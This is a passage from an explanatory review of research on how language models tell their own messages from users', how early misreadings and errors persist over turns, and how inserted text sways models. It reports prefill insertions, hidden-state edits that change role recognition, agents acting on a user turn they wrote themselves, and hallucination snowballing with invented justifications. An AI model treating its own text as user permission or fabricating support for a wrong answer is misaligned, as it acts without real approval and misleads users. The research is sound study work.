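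Recognition can also depend on small details of formatting. The template of Qwen3.8-27B, one of Alibaba's models, puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages. Li and colleagues removed these blocks using the template's own option. When the model answered without reasoning first, the share of its own messages it recognized fell from 79% to 10%. When it reasoned first, it still recognized 63% of them. A programmer who changes how a harness formats old messages could therefore make the model worse at recognizing its own, even if the role tags stay the same.

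It is unclear why some models have a self-index. Two older Qwen models have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index, so training must play a part. Li and colleagues suspect that the self-index comes from reinforcement learning inside an agent harness, where a model does better if it keeps its own records separate from everything else, but they have not compared models before and after such training.

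### Removing and installing the mark

To find out whether models use the self-index, Li and colleagues edited it. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the hidden states of a text differed most between the assistant and user versions. They then changed the hidden states along those directions only:

x_new = x + (y − x)BBᵀ

Here x is a token's hidden state, y is the same token's hidden state in the version with the other tag, and B contains the eight directions. The edit replaces x's values along those directions with y's and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

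The experiment covered six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. When assistant messages were given the user's values, every model stopped recognizing them as its own, claiming at most 7% of them. The reverse edit made models claim user messages as their own, but its strength varied: in one model it closed only 9% of the gap between the two kinds of message, and in another it closed more than all of it. The same edit along eight random directions had much less effect. After the edits, the models could still report the last number in the text and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

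Asking a model who wrote something may bring out an ability that it never uses in ordinary work. Li and colleagues therefore designed a guessing game that tests this ability without asking about authorship. One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other guesses it. The model sees a message in which the writer claims to be the setter. If the message is under the assistant tag, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is under the user tag, the model should guess a number. The wording is the same in both cases, so the model has to work out its role from the tag to respond correctly.

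gpt-oss-120b acted as the setter in every game in which the announcement was its own, but in none of them after the researchers removed the mark. Installing the mark in gpt-oss-20b made it treat the user's announcement as its own in more of the games, an increase of 56 or 72 percentage points depending on the wording of the rules. Removing the mark from Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning changed nothing, so that model must have had another way to distinguish its own announcements from the user's. No edit in the reported games moved a model in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

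Two of the six models, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, did not reach the edits because in nearly all their trial games they acted as the setter even when the user had made the announcement. Both had narrowly passed the question about authorship, so a model can show some recognition of who wrote a text when asked and still act as though the user's words were its own.

In the game, the tag on a single sentence determined the model's next move. So when text has no strong style of its own, a harness can change what the model does just by putting the text under the wrong tag.

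### A line that sounds like the user

The two studies seem to disagree because they used different kinds of text. Ye and colleagues found that tags hardly matter, while Li and colleagues found models that recognise their own messages by the tag alone. Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b. Li and colleagues used neutral text, such as a description of a ledger page, which has no recognisable style. The model identified 78% of its own messages as its own when only the tag showed who had written them. Ye and colleagues used chat messages, whose recognisable style outweighed the tag, so users' messages under a tool tag still received a user score of 88%.

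This suggests that a model rarely mistakes its own ordinary assistant prose for the user's. "There are five typos. The first is in the title" sounds like an assistant and is under the assistant tag, so both cues agree. Even under a user tag, the answers about tomatoes had a user score of 1%. But "leave them, please deploy" sounds like a user when the agent writes it. If style outweighs the assistant tag as it outweighed the tool tag, the model will treat this correctly tagged line as the user's permission.

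This is an inference, because neither study put user-style text under an assistant tag. A model might rely more on the assistant tag than on the tool tag to identify who wrote the text, since chat tuning trains it on the text that follows the assistant tag. People also wrote the user messages in the 200 conversations, and a model's imitation of a user may read differently. The inference would explain sessions like those that Dwyer and Young reported, in which Claude acted on a user turn it had written itself. Ye and colleagues also make this connection in a web article about their paper, but they did not measure it. Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't run a role probe on it.

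*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) comes close to testing this directly in the text models write. Models wrote the next message under a user tag, and another model sorted the results. The gpt-oss models copied or paraphrased the assistant's reply in 70.2% of cases, while Qwen3.5 models repeated the original prompt in 78.5%. Going by the probe results, gpt-oss would probably still read its own paraphrase as assistant text under the user tag. A repeated prompt would sound like the user but would give the model no new permission.

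Neither habit resembles "please deploy". But the conversations came from benchmarks such as school maths problems, and a user who has just received the answer to one has little reason to write back. An agent that has just offered to publish a draft invites a much more obvious reply. To settle this, researchers could collect self-written user turns from real agent sessions and compare their user scores with those of genuine user messages, under both tags.

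Good recognition would in any case prevent only misattribution, and not anchoring on own text.

### Recognising text the model really wrote

Li and colleagues counted a message as the model's own if it appeared under the assistant tag, even though they had supplied the text themselves. A deployed model also has these tags to work with, but the experiments leave open whether a model can recognise text it actually generated. If it can, it might notice when it has written a user turn itself.

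*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for signs that a model recognizes its own text by measuring the entropy of its predictions, H = −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Entropy is low when most of the probability falls on a few tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other chat models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared under the assistant tag, under the user tag or with no tags. The base model, which had not gone through chat tuning, showed no such difference.

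To check whether Llama's answers are simply easy for any model to predict, the researchers had five models read one another's text. Each model's predictions had the lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. At about 70 billion, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms). For comparison, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

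In OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with public versions from each stage of training, the effect first appeared with chat tuning, and at that stage only in text under the assistant tag. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text under the user tag and to untagged text.

So a line the model wrote may carry some sign of its author even when it is tagged as the user's. But that sign is hard to separate from predictability. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising each incoming token is, and a real user's text can be unsurprising too. When an agent asks "Shall I commit?", "Yes, please" is easy to predict whether the user or the model writes it. The signal would then be least useful where a false approval fits the conversation best.

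A model uses a different mechanism when asked directly whether it wrote something. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then to report whether someone else had supplied the start of its answer. After the model had written its own answer, they replaced the internal states it had stored for the user's request with those from a request about haggis. The model then reported that someone else had supplied the start of its answer. This happened in all eight topics they tried, though the timing of the replacement mattered in some.

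The model had apparently chosen a food while reading the request, and it later judged whether it had written the answer by comparing the answer with that plan. Replacing the stored states just before the judgment was enough to change it, so the comparison happens only when the model has to report who wrote the answer. Work published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also found that some Claude models can use recalled intentions to tell their own outputs from text inserted as theirs.

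As G. and Lindsey recount, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own writing. Another group attributed the favouritism to predictability, but a third found that predictability was a poor guide to how a small Llama model answered when asked about authorship. Having two mechanisms might explain these results, since confidence and explicit judgement may depend on different parts of the model.

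### Words put into the model's mouth

Researchers can study closed models only by testing their behaviour. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the assistant's side of a conversation and asked the models whether they had written it. They chose harmless questions on which each model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and made the inserted text argue for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing text that was its own. With stronger prompting, it detected up to 95% of the insertions placed in its reasoning.

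Detection and behaviour often did not match. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without detecting the insertion in 28% of trials. In another 4%, it detected the insertion but still went along with it. A mismatch in style mostly affected whether the model detected the insertion, while a mismatch in preference mostly affected whether it returned to its usual preference. A model may therefore drop a wrong position because it disagrees with it, without realising that someone else wrote it.

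The results were less consistent when the models looked back on longer software tasks. Gemini and GPT-5.2 models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some answers depended on hidden formatting that the test software had left in the messages. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would remark on a replaced reply without being asked. The models almost never did, and the only ones that ever did were Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

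These tests attribute someone else's words to the model, not the model's words to the user, but they still bear on how well a model keeps track of authorship. They suggest that an agent is unlikely to flag a misattribution without being asked. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that share internal memory with a partner instead of exchanging text. A Qwen model correctly assigned both its own priority and its partner's in only 11.3% of episodes. Asking the model about the mix-up did not help, because when the linked memory was a copy of its own, it still reported foreign content in 93.9% of answers.

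Long agent sessions are harder than most of these tests because the model's own sentences alternate with files, web pages and tool results. G. and Lindsey used short, simple prompts, and they do not know whether the recognition they measured also occurs in long agent sessions.

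## Conversation experiments: what an early misreading of the user does to later turns

When a model misreads a request in its first reply, the user's next messages give it a chance to recover. To test whether models do recover, researchers have revealed a request bit by bit, and have deleted the model's earlier replies to see whether the next answer improves.

### One request in several pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into shards, short messages that together contain the same information. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The first shard contains only the general question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that he is fighting his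 sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

A model that is given every detail except the melting will probably calculate 60/20 = 3 hours. But 8 snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 per hour, and the correct answer is 5 hours. To reach it, the model has to replace an answer it has already written.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had access to all the shards, and at each turn it chose one that fitted the conversation and rephrased it. The tested model could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem, and nobody told it that more information was coming. Software scored each complete answer. The conversation ended at the first correct answer or when the shards ran out, so the model could try again after a wrong answer if shards remained.

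The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions in six kinds of task, with ten runs of each instruction in each condition. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by 39% on average relative to the complete instruction. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* lists it as a Best Paper Award winner. GPT-4.1's scores, out of 100, show how the drop varied by task:

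| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column is a control in which the models received all the pieces of the instructions in one message. They reached 95.1% of their original score on average, so splitting the instructions lost little information, and most of the drop comes from spreading the pieces over several turns.

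Few people reveal a request in five or more tiny steps, so Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models did worse even with two pieces, the equivalent of a request and one clarification.

### Lost reliability

With ten runs per instruction, it is possible to tell whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had only become inconsistent. Laban and Hayashi measured aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly a model's best result, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or between a good run and a bad one. Over several turns, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction ended about 50 points apart.

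So the models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went. We would expect this if a model guesses early and then treats its guess as evidence of what the user wants, since the result would then depend on whether the first guess was right.

Making the models less random helped much less over several turns than on complete instructions. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 to 2.8, but in one comparison over several turns, only from 41.0 to 31.8. Even at zero, commercial models are not perfectly repeatable, and Laban and Hayashi suggest that one different token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

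### Reasons to suspect the model's earlier answers

Models did worse in conversations where they answered early. In the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first complete answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The scoring should have favoured early answers, because they left the model more attempts. This is only a correlation, since the problems a model answers too soon may also be harder for it.

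The answers also got longer as the conversation went on. On three of the four tasks where Laban and Hayashi measured length, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the complete instruction, but later attempts kept growing. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters when the instruction was spread over several turns, compared with 668 when it was given all at once. The models seem to have kept adding to old answers when they should have started again.

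In a further test, a final message repeated everything the user had said. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the reminder. It scored 90.9 when given the same information in a single message with no earlier conversation. Both the reminder and the single message contained the whole request, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered the score by about 14 points. The model's own answers are an obvious possible cause, but the input was also longer and contained every piece of the request twice.

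Translation was the exception. Laban and Hayashi gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document two sentences at a time, and neither did noticeably worse than with the whole document, so having many turns does not by itself make a model perform worse. The models never had to revise their earlier translations, because each new pair of sentences left them valid.

Other causes contribute. When models summarised documents that arrived over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the last summary went to documents from the eighth turn, against 8% for the second and third. The models made less use of the middle of the conversation, which could make them miss a correction there even if they did not favour their earlier answers.

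### Where the drop stands in 2026

Laban's team repeated the tests with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, reports that the average drop in accuracy fell from 39% to 33%. The biggest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

In September, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a second rerun of the same six tasks, by a different team from the one that studied the self-index. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. Grok 4.5 had the best score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model that does well on a single prompt won't necessarily be robust in conversation.

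GPT-4o was tested in both the original study and this rerun. It lost about 28 points in the original study, calculated from its scores there, and 19.3 in the rerun. The model was the same, so the difference of about 9 points must come from the test conditions, such as the rerun's temperature of zero. Comparing GPT-5.6 Luna's loss of 13.7 points in the rerun with figures from 2025 would therefore exaggerate the progress. Within the rerun, Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o.

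The drop also occurs when models can look things up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same design to question answering and found a loss both with and without a search system. With search, part of the loss came instead from the search results, which changed when a question was split.

### A correction that repairs half the mistake

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which an error persisted after a correction. A user wanted to draw a chart in an Android app with a code library called Vico. GPT-5.2 wrote a program whose opening lines tell the computer where to find the parts of the library, but it had guessed the locations, and they do not exist.

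The user replied that this was wrong and pasted the correct way to build the chart in version 1.6.5. GPT-5.2 answered "You're right" and changed the function names to match, but it kept the invented locations, which were still there a turn later.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 the same user messages without its earlier replies. This time it wrote the correct locations, so its earlier mistakes didn't come from a lack of knowledge. In the original conversation, it most likely started from its old program and changed only what the user had objected to.

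GPT-5.2 understood what the user wanted here but carried forward a factual error. A model can also carry forward a misreading of the request. In another conversation, a user asked the small model Qwen3-4B how to call one Python function inside another, received a tutorial, and then wrote "Reflect on your response". The model wrote a second tutorial on the same subject. When the conversation history did not include the first tutorial, the model at least tried to reflect.

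### Deleting the model's replies

In the assistant omission condition, Huang and colleagues kept the user's messages and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder, so the turns still alternated. They also added a system message explaining the placeholders and telling the model to answer only the newest message.

They tried this on 103 of the maths problems that Laban and Hayashi had split. With the full record, the models did about as badly as in the original study. Without their own replies, the models recovered part of the lost accuracy. One problem was to work out how much tea there was at the start of a party, given that four students drank 1.5 quarts each, sixteen drank 2 quarts each, and 10 quarts were left. The correct total is 6 + 32 + 10 = 48 quarts, or 12 gallons.

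The user first told GPT-5.2 about the four students, and it answered 4 gallons. When the user added the sixteen, the model treated them as replacing the four and calculated 32 + 10 = 42 quarts, or 10.5 gallons. Without its interim answer in the record, it added both groups and got 12 gallons. The interim answer apparently changed how the model interpreted the next message, even though that answer was correct given the information so far.

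The cause of an error is sometimes less clear. In a problem about cutting planks from an 80-foot tree, Qwen3-4B assumed that the trunk was 10 inches thick and ended with $97.80 instead of $96. The thickness cancels out when one volume is divided by another, so the assumption alone would not have changed the answer. But it led the model to work with volumes, and the model miscalculated the first one as 44.2 cubic feet instead of about 43.6, then reused that figure at every later step.

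Li and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on all six tasks. They took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. Spreading the request over several turns had lowered these models' scores by about 18.6 points on average, so replacing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

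Results varied widely around that average. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points when its replies were removed from the conversation. Since each model counts equally, the other four must have gained about 7 points on average, or about 40% of their loss. Scores rose 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling software tools but fell 13.3 points on writing Python programs. The earlier drafts of a program probably contained correct code that the model could build on.

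In the tasks with a right or wrong answer, deletion turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones (15%) into failures. Some of the changes in both directions were probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of their edits to single replies three times each, only 43 had an effect in the same direction every time.

The content of the replies, not their length, explains the gain. For 264 conversations, the researchers compared the word "Acknowledged" with the same word repeated to the length of the original reply. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short version and 6.8 with the long one. The researchers chose the candidates before seeing how the long version performed, so they could not have picked favourable cases.

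They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This share is inflated because a failed conversation has little room to get worse and each one had about six replies to try replacing. Most replacements (57.6%) didn't change the result. The harmful replies were spread throughout the conversations and were only slightly more likely to come early, so a user who wants to undo a misreading can't assume the first reply caused it.

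All these tests replay messages the user had already sent. A real user would have reacted differently to different replies and might have cleared up the misunderstanding sooner.

### Context pollution in real conversations

Split benchmark questions are artificial, so Huang and colleagues also used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.2 answer the users' messages and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to look for context pollution in each answer. Haiku flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), and 59 of 150 conversations (39.3%) had at least one flagged turn.

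The most common kind was intent override, in which the model follows the story, assumption or task in one of its earlier answers instead of the user's current instruction. The second tutorial on Python functions is an example. Intent override affected 39 turns, or about one in nineteen, and is the kind closest to a misreading of the user. Code carried over incorrectly accounted for 30 turns and invented facts for 27.

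These figures are rough estimates of how often the problem occurs in chats of this type. The conversations were five to ten rounds long and came from a keyword search, so they are not a random sample of ChatGPT use. The researchers checked some of the flagged turns themselves, which can reveal false alarms but not cases Haiku missed. Haiku was also instructed to flag only clearly harmful carry-over and leave ordinary continuity alone, but people may also disagree about which is which.

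### Replacing the answers with filler

A long conversation history can make a model's answers worse regardless of its content. To separate this effect from context pollution, Huang and colleagues returned to the 96 turns that Haiku had flagged for one of the three most common kinds of context pollution. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with filler of the same length, taken from random Wikipedia articles or, for the coding cases, random Python code. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Haiku found no context pollution in any of the new answers.

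The researchers conclude that the content of the earlier replies causes the problem, rather than the length of the record. The result of 96 out of 96 fits that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, for two reasons.

One is selection, because the test used only turns that Haiku had already flagged. The sample therefore included any chance errors by GPT-5.2 and any false alarms by Haiku, and some of these would have vanished on a second try even with the original replies still in place. The experiment did not run that comparison. But chance can't account for the whole result. If even one flag in ten would have come back, and the turns were independent, the probability of seeing none in 96 turns would be 0.9⁹⁶, or about 0.00004.

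The other reason is that Haiku, as the judge, had to decide whether an earlier reply had harmed the new answer. After an unrelated Wikipedia page, there was no earlier program or claim to carry over, so "absent" was almost the only possible verdict. GPT-5.2 could have repeated a factual mistake from its own knowledge without Haiku counting it as context pollution. The zero therefore shows that the source of the carry-over was gone, but not that all 96 answers were good. The length test by Li and colleagues is better evidence on this point because it scored the answers themselves and included conversations that had gone well.

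In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text", although it had written none of them. The assistant tag was apparently enough for it to treat the filler as its own.

### Trusting its own text or mistaking it for the user's

Deleting a reply helps both when the model trusted its own guess too much and when it believed the user had said it, because both errors require the guess to be in the conversation. The experiments therefore support the claim that models anchor on their own text, but they don't test whether models mistake that text for the user's. Every message carried the correct role tag, and no one asked the models where a requirement had come from.

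Laban and Hayashi found that models did worse on five of the six tasks when their replies were longer. They suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with the user's requirements. They did not test this. One test would be to let a model make an assumption, wait until it acts on that assumption, and then ask it who set the condition.

The few clues in the transcripts favour anchoring. When corrected about Vico, GPT-5.2 answered "You're right", treating the faulty program as its own work, but it still reused part of the program. None of these conversations resembles the typo session, where the agent wrote the user's reply itself, because all the user messages in the experiments came from people or from a separate model.

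### When the model needs what it wrote

Most people don't split a maths problem into pieces, and in ordinary conversations the model's replies are often worth keeping. Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations and had four models answer with different amounts of history. GPT-5 compared each answer with one based on the full history. The table counts the models whose answers with less history were at least as good, or worse by only a small margin.

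| What the model could see besides the new message | Quality of the answer | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| User messages only (assistant omission) | 1 of 4 models | 2 of 4 models |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 models | 0 of 4 models |

The models often did better with the summaries than with the full replies. Their next answers were about 25% shorter and less likely to repeat old material. In one case, a user who had received a long program asked for a small function with a different purpose. With the full record, the model reused the old program and never wrote the function. With a one-sentence summary that described the program's purpose but included none of its code, the model wrote the function.

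Removing the assistant's replies altogether lowered quality somewhat, mostly on follow-up questions. For example, "The second one is not working" is unclear when the list it refers to has been removed. But 36.4% of the later user messages were new requests that needed no history, and for these, removing the replies worked about as well as keeping the full history.

These comparisons depend on GPT-5's judgement. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts on quality and agreed with 74. In the main comparison, other models had written the replies in the record, since these came from the original conversations. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, assistant omission did better than the full record for gpt-oss-20b and the small DeepSeek model, but still lowered quality for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2.

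Because the replies help in some turns and hurt in others, Huang and colleagues built a filter that decides each time whether to keep them. A small statistical model estimates P, the probability that GPT-5 would prefer the answer based on the full record. The filter then subtracts a charge for length:

score = P − λ × (length of the model's earlier replies / average length)

The filter keeps the replies if the score reaches a set threshold. The number λ determines how much a long record counts against keeping them. With suitable settings, the filter preserved more than 99% of the performance of the full record while using 87% of the tokens. But it predicted GPT-5's preferences only weakly, with an F1 score of 0.61 (1 is perfect), which suggests that even with the whole conversation available, it is hard to tell in advance whether a model's own words will help it.

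Dropping every assistant reply fails for agents that use tools. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested this method, called assistant omission, on tau2-bench, where an agent solves telephone customers' problems by looking things up and changing settings. Every model scored 0%, because deleting the replies also deleted the results of its tool calls. An agent that can't see it has already told a customer to restart the phone will give the same advice again.

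## Step-by-step experiments: whether one error makes the next more likely

The conversation experiments compare finished sessions, so they show that a model's earlier replies can make its final answer worse, but not how errors accumulate from step to step. To measure that, researchers use tasks where they can check every step, such as adding numbers or naming a senator's university. These tasks test facts and running totals, and none requires the model to work out what a user wants.

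### A wrong answer and its invented support

When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered that it was not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and in a separate session GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, called this hallucination snowballing. The model commits to a wrong answer, then supports it with false claims that it can identify as false when asked about them separately.

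Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a particular university, and the third whether a list of twelve flights connected two cities. GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time. A model can't search for divisors in the computation behind a single token, so GPT-4 often guessed wrong, and its explanation then had to fit the guess. A 2024 version of the paper added Llama 2.

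| Model | Wrong answers | False claims the model recognised separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.1% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 66.7% | 93.7% |

The last column may overstate the models' ability to recognise false factors. Every number in the first set was prime, so "No" was the right reply to every follow-up question about a factor. A model that tended to say "No" would score well even if it couldn't check the factor. GPT-3.5 didn't have this tendency, since it rejected only 36.9% of its false factors. GPT-4 rejected 92.5%, and a tendency to say "No" could explain part of that.

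Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions made the models reason before they answered. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and GPT-3.5's from 60.1% to 9.4%, while Llama 2 did not improve. Both GPT models still got more than half the questions wrong when each one combined three questions, such as asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, so guessing in the first word is now less of a problem. A wrong step in the reasoning can still cause errors in later steps. For example, GPT-3.5 listed three flights out of a city that had two, then chose the one that did not exist.

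### Whether the model knew better

Zhang and colleagues' definition of snowballing requires that the model could have recognised the truth. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this on 111 wrong answers from three models, including a reasoning model. They replaced the first wrong fact in each answer with the correct one and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the improvement did not depend on giving the model the truth. When Sadi and colleagues asked for the fact on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases.

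These questions concerned obscure facts. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found more unused knowledge on short questions. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 when it committed to another. This share rose with model size across 18 models. A first error can therefore come from missing knowledge or from an unlucky choice, and the model has the knowledge to correct itself only in the second case.

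Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how errors follow one another in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model was still more accurate in both situations. After a supported claim, it made an unsupported one 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives about 50% and 80% after an unsupported claim.

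Errors can also cluster because the model knows little about a topic, without one error causing the next. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In another test, a stronger model helped choose the words between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This suggests that the link between errors is partly causal, although guidance from a stronger model is an unusual kind of help.

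### A running total over many turns

Factual questions vary in difficulty, so a cleaner test repeats the same easy step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the user sent one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The model only has to carry out the steps, because the plan comes from the user and the knowledge from the dictionary.

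Seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models did this without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its sessions. That corresponds to an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, because 0.955¹⁵ ≈ 0.5.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately by checking whether the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early slip does not make every later turn count as an error. If the chance of a slip stayed constant, this score would be the same at turn 100 as at turn 2, but it fell as the sessions went on. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Keeping a running total of numbers the user supplied directly was harder, and combining that with the lookup was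 harder still.

### Planting errors in the history

As a session continues, the record gets longer and contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If only length mattered, accuracy would not depend on the share of errors.

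Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length alone does some harm. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model's error rate rises because it sees its own earlier errors in the history.

Larger models stayed accurate over longer histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. A history of wrong totals is also a set of examples, so a model that is good at continuing patterns may continue the errors. Exposure bias, the lack of training in continuing from mistakes, could also contribute.

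*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested agents built on small models and found that seeing a tool call fail could make them more likely to make the same call again, even when the record clearly marked it as a failure. If the error message repeated the failed call, as Python error messages often do, the tendency rose by 0.71 nats, roughly doubling the likelihood of a repeat. After the same call had failed twice, the effect was 3.33 nats larger than after one failure.

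### Reasoning, shorter histories and majority votes

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have led them to approach each turn afresh.

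Ordinary models (Gemma 3) still got worse as the share of errors in their artificial history rose, even when they were asked to reason step by step and the history included matching reasoning for each answer. The researchers had difficulty constructing a fair history because a wrong total can come from a bad lookup or a bad addition, and the reasoning would differ in each case.

They also tried three other remedies:

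- **Shorter histories** helped Gemma3-12B, and the fewer turns it could see, the longer it kept going. This suits a running total because the next step needs only the latest value, but a model could not drop older turns so freely in a task that depends on them.
- **Self-checking** had mixed results. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first when told to recheck their total, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.
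- **Majority votes** helped only slightly. Gemma3-12B produced several answers per turn, using about as many tokens in total as step-by-step reasoning would have needed, and the most common answer won. Reasoning used the tokens better.

Reasoning protects a model less when it has to engage with a wrong solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with wrong draft solutions and told them to check each draft before writing their own solution. On a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 51.9% to 18.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 81.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In an arithmetic puzzle, the solutions they wrote after seeing a wrong draft also resembled that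 draft more than the solutions they wrote without it.

The drafts came from a few strong open models, so most models were not reading their own mistakes. The difference from the running-total task still makes sense, because the Qwen3 reasoning models ignored their earlier answers in that task, while Cheng and colleagues made the models read and assess the drafts. An agent that has to build on its earlier work is closer to the models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

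### An error that persists without multiplying

A rising error rate alone does not establish self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B without reasoning on a series of 400 short records. For each record, the model had to update a count of the records so far, add two numbers and copy some text. If a record's code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers. The model's real answers, including its mistakes, stayed in the history.

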